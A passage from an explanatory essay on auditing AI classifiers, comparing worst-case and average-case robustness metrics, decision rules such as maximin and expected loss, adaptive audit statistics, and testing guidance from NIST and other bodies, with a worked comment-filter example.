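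However, engineers don't usually require catastrophic failure to be impossible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by random testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an error, or over 340,000 years. Aviation engineers therefore also model how a system can fail. Searching for failing inputs can similarly help audit a classifier by revealing a failure mechanism that random testing would take too long to find.

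The choice also depends on whether the complaint concerns a person or a group. A user who asks why the filter removed a particular comment needs a test of that comment, repeated if the filter's output varies. A charity that believes the filter silences a whole community needs a signed average.

Finally, to estimate an average disparity, an auditor needs to know roughly how common each input is. A website that has run for ten years can learn this by sampling its own comments, but one about to open in a new country has no comments from there to sample. It can still search for failures, because a search requires only a list of possible inputs. If the new users will probably resemble its current users, the website could instead calculate the largest disparity in any population similar to the current one, as Ehyaei and colleagues did for lenders.

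### Maximin and expected loss

The choice between worst-case and expected-case metrics resembles an older choice between two rules for making decisions under uncertainty. The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The expected-loss rule is to choose the option with the lowest total harm after weighting the harm of each outcome by its probability.

Suppose the website must choose between two filters.

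| Filter | Ordinary abuse missed | Spammers' abuse missed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 100% |
| Q | 10% | 30% |

Maximin favours Q, because its worst miss rate is 30% and P's is 100%. The expected-loss choice depends on how much of the abuse comes from spammers. If their share is 1%, P misses about 6% of all abuse and Q misses about 10%. If it is 20%, P misses 24% and Q misses 14%. The two filters miss the same amount when spammers send about 6.7% of the abuse.

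The usual objection to maximin is that it ignores probability. It would favour Q even if spammers sent only one in a million abusive comments and the website missed twice as much ordinary abuse as a result. Worst-case metrics have the same weakness. A wide enough search will find failures in any classifier, so a company that fixes only the worst ones might spend months on strange sentences that nobody will write while a common misspelling affects thousands of people.

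The usual objection to expected loss is that it ignores who bears the harm. If the auditor counts days of lost access, blocking one person for a year is as bad as blocking 365 people for a day each, though most of us would think the year-long block is worse. The auditor could give long blocks more weight, but would then have to decide how much.

An average can also hide failures that affect small groups, as it did with the lender's 40 older women, and the smallest groups may not appear in the sample at all. Suppose a site has a million users, 12 of whom belong to a religious sect, and its filter removes every comment in which they name their faith. A random sample of 10,000 users would probably include none of them, but a search over names of religions could find the problem in minutes. Finding such failures is the best reason to run worst-case tests even when nobody is attacking the system.

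The best reason to use expected-case tests is that they measure harm people experience. If filter P wrongly removes 20,000 comments a month and filter Q removes 2,000, users of Q are better off in an obvious way, even if an attack can find a failing sentence for each.

The two rules often agree when a filter faces an opponent. If spammers send only 1% of the abuse, expected loss favours P, but they will probably send more once they learn that P never stops them. If their share rises above 6.7%, both rules favour Q. Last month's share is the wrong probability for an auditor to use, because the choice of filter changes that share.

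Some researchers report a worst-case figure beside an average instead of choosing one. *GF-Score* (2026) calculates a classifier's guaranteed robustness for each category it recognises, then reports the lowest value, citing the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin. Another of its measures is the mean minus a penalty for inequality between categories. The auditor chooses the size of the penalty, so the compromise between average robustness and equality is explicit but left to the auditor's judgement.

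### Ranking, finding defects and certifying

An auditor who wants to rank models needs a metric that distinguishes them, usually an average over many variations. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded standard test questions for language models without changing their meaning. Some models' average performance fell by as much as 21%, and a single change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. A ranking based on one wording may therefore reflect the choice of words.

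A developer looking for defects should search where failures seem likely and use each result to decide where to look next. But Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that results gathered this way can't be used to estimate an average.

Zhou and colleagues developed a way to draw a narrower conclusion from this kind of search. They define a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share of the inputs and on which the system's average performance is below a target, so one strange comment doesn't count as a failure mode. The auditor repeatedly picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it, and updates a running total that starts at 1.

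Suppose the target is 90% accuracy and the auditor suspects that some subgroup has only 70%. Each case multiplies the total by its probability at 70% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%:

error: 0.3/0.1 = 3; correct answer: 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

Three errors in a row raise the total to 27. Four errors and five correct answers, in any order, give about 23. If every subgroup meets the target, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how the auditor chooses the subgroups or when they stop. An auditor whose total reaches 20 can therefore report a failure mode with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

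Certifying a system is harder, because a clean result may only mean the auditor looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues use a second calculation to test the claim that the auditor's search will find a failure mode within a set budget. Rejecting that claim means the system has passed this audit. Passing supports a general claim of robustness only if the search would eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues recommend combining expert judgement, which helps when there is little data, with automated methods that will eventually cover the whole range of inputs.

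### Two versions of one test

An auditor can often get both an average and a worst case from the same set of test sentences. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing a system along one named dimension at a time, such as spelling, dialect or gender pronouns. Ordinary attacks often change several dimensions at once, which can produce unnatural sentences and makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

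For each of *n* test inputs, a program generates a set of variants *C*<sub>*i*</sub> along the chosen dimension and measures how well the system does on each. If *v*(*c*) is its performance on variant *c*, with higher values better, the results are

average case = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> mean<sub>*c*∈*C*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *v*(*c*),

worst case = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*c*∈*C*<sub>*i*</sub></sub> *v*(*c*).

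Suppose an auditor tests a filter on two threats, each with four spellings, and records the probability it gives to the correct label.

| Threat | Four spellings | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Both | – | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The average-case result is 0.80 and the worst-case result is 0.55, a difference of 0.25. Tan and colleagues advise setting the pass mark as a limit on this difference, which shows how unevenly the system treats variants that should get the same answer.

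A poor system could still meet a limit on the difference. A filter with results of 0.55 and 0.50 would meet a limit of 0.1, while one with 0.95 and 0.80 would fail, although the second is better in both cases. Auditors should therefore also set a minimum for at least one of the results. Tan and colleagues suggest publishing both results in the system's documentation.

Tan and colleagues describe the worst-case result as a lower bound on performance along the dimension, but it reflects only the variants the program tried. A developer could therefore make the difference look smaller by testing fewer variants.

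Tan and colleagues' wider framework, DOCTOR, has six steps. Experts and representatives of the people affected first agree on the dimensions, the measures and the pass marks. Developers or auditors then define a set of possible variants for each dimension, build the tests, run them, observe how the system performs in use, and revise the requirements. Regulators might set minimum standards for an industry, and a company's staff might set stricter ones. Tan and colleagues want regulators to keep their tests hidden from developers so that nobody can tune a system to pass them.

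One of their examples is a filter for violent posts on social media. A mistake could leave a real threat online or send the police after someone harmless. They want the filter to ignore dialect, unusual spelling and switches between languages, partly because earlier filters wrongly flagged posts in African American English more often. But it should distinguish a group member using a reclaimed slur from an outsider using it as an insult. An auditor could reasonably compare averages for dialect, where the concern is unequal treatment of ordinary users, and use the worst-case metric for spelling, which people can change deliberately.

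The framework can't guarantee that its test sentences are realistic. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a program meant to produce African American English might produce sentences that its speakers would never use. This is a problem for both the average and worst-case results, but especially for the worst case, which may depend on one unrealistic sentence.

### How later guidance treats the choice

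Later advice often supports reporting both worst-case and average results. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance on testing language models, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft already allows high-stakes assessments to focus on worst-case behaviour. It proposes that NIST also recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the range of severity alongside average performance, but it doesn't propose a limit on the difference between worst-case and average results.

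Rabanser and colleagues, whose research the comment summarises, measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals. This is an average-case test with a baseline. They treat safety separately, calculating

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation).

The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide the 1% of cases in which an otherwise well-behaved system causes a catastrophe. But the safety score is itself based on an expected loss. It gives a severe violation a weight of 1 and a minor one 0.25, so a system with severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4%. An auditor would need to see the frequency and severity of violations separately to tell the two systems apart.

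The International Network's guidance leans towards the average case. It recommends test conditions close to real use instead of contrived ones, and leaves adversarial testing out of its scope. But the document mainly covers tests of what models can do and suggests combining them with other methods, so it isn't an argument against worst-case tests.

*Statement 28* of the Australian government's guidance requires agencies to test AI systems with edge cases and extreme conditions, but only recommends adversarial testing. *Statement 26* suggests repeating a test case when outputs vary, and mentions setting both minimum values and averages.

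Tamponi and colleagues object to giving every industry the same general instructions. They argue that a claim of robustness is too vague unless it states which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. For a filter that selects videos for children, excluding a harmless video matters less than including a harmful one, so an auditor should mainly check whether perturbations let harmful videos through. They want European standards to include tests for particular uses. Some of those standards are still at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists August 4, 2026 as the start of DIN's project on the part about accuracy.

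NIST has also moved towards tailored testing. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organisation's own objectives. This flexibility suits the variety of AI systems, but it lets a company choose objectives that its system already meets, so readers need to know what the company chose and why.

### What the report should state

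A reader can't interpret "the filter passed" or "the disparity is 0.2 points" without knowing how the auditor got the result. For the comment filter, the report could include the following.

| Item | Comment filter audit |
|---|---|
| Set searched | One swap, from group A's word to group B's; separately, one typo in each abusive comment |
| Distribution | A random sample of last year's comments about group A; every typo equally likely |
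| Search effort | One swap per comment; random typos only, with no attack |
| Sign convention | Positive means more removals when the comment mentions group B |
| Uncertainty | Disparity of 0.2 points, with a 95% margin of 0.12 |
| Failing examples | A random sample of flips in each direction, with human judgements; the typos that worked |

An audit's result can depend on which inputs the auditor searches, even if the classifier doesn't change. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) studies audits that compare each person with similar people. It keeps the model's predictions fixed and examines how the result shifts when the auditor changes who counts as similar. The report on the comment filter should therefore list the exact words and typos tested, so that another auditor can repeat the test.

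The margin of error depends on which population the auditor wants to describe. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on the wider population they represent. If the filter always gives the same answer for the same comment, its disparity on these 100,000 comments is exactly 0.2 points. The margin of 0.12 applies when the auditor uses that figure to estimate the disparity on other comments of the same kind.

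The typo rate needs a margin of error too. If 100 typos out of a million worked, the true rate is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000. If the auditor tried only 10,000 typos and one worked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000.

Readers should also know who ran the audit and what access they had. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends stating the auditor's identity, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the resources available, the safeguards on the process, and who reviewed the work. For the comment filter, readers should know whether the auditor drew the sample or the website supplied it, and whether the filter's developers saw the test in advance.

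Publishing the failing examples lets readers check whether the flipped predictions are real errors, but it also shows spammers which typos get past the filter. The auditor should send the examples to the website first and publish them after the website has fixed the filter.
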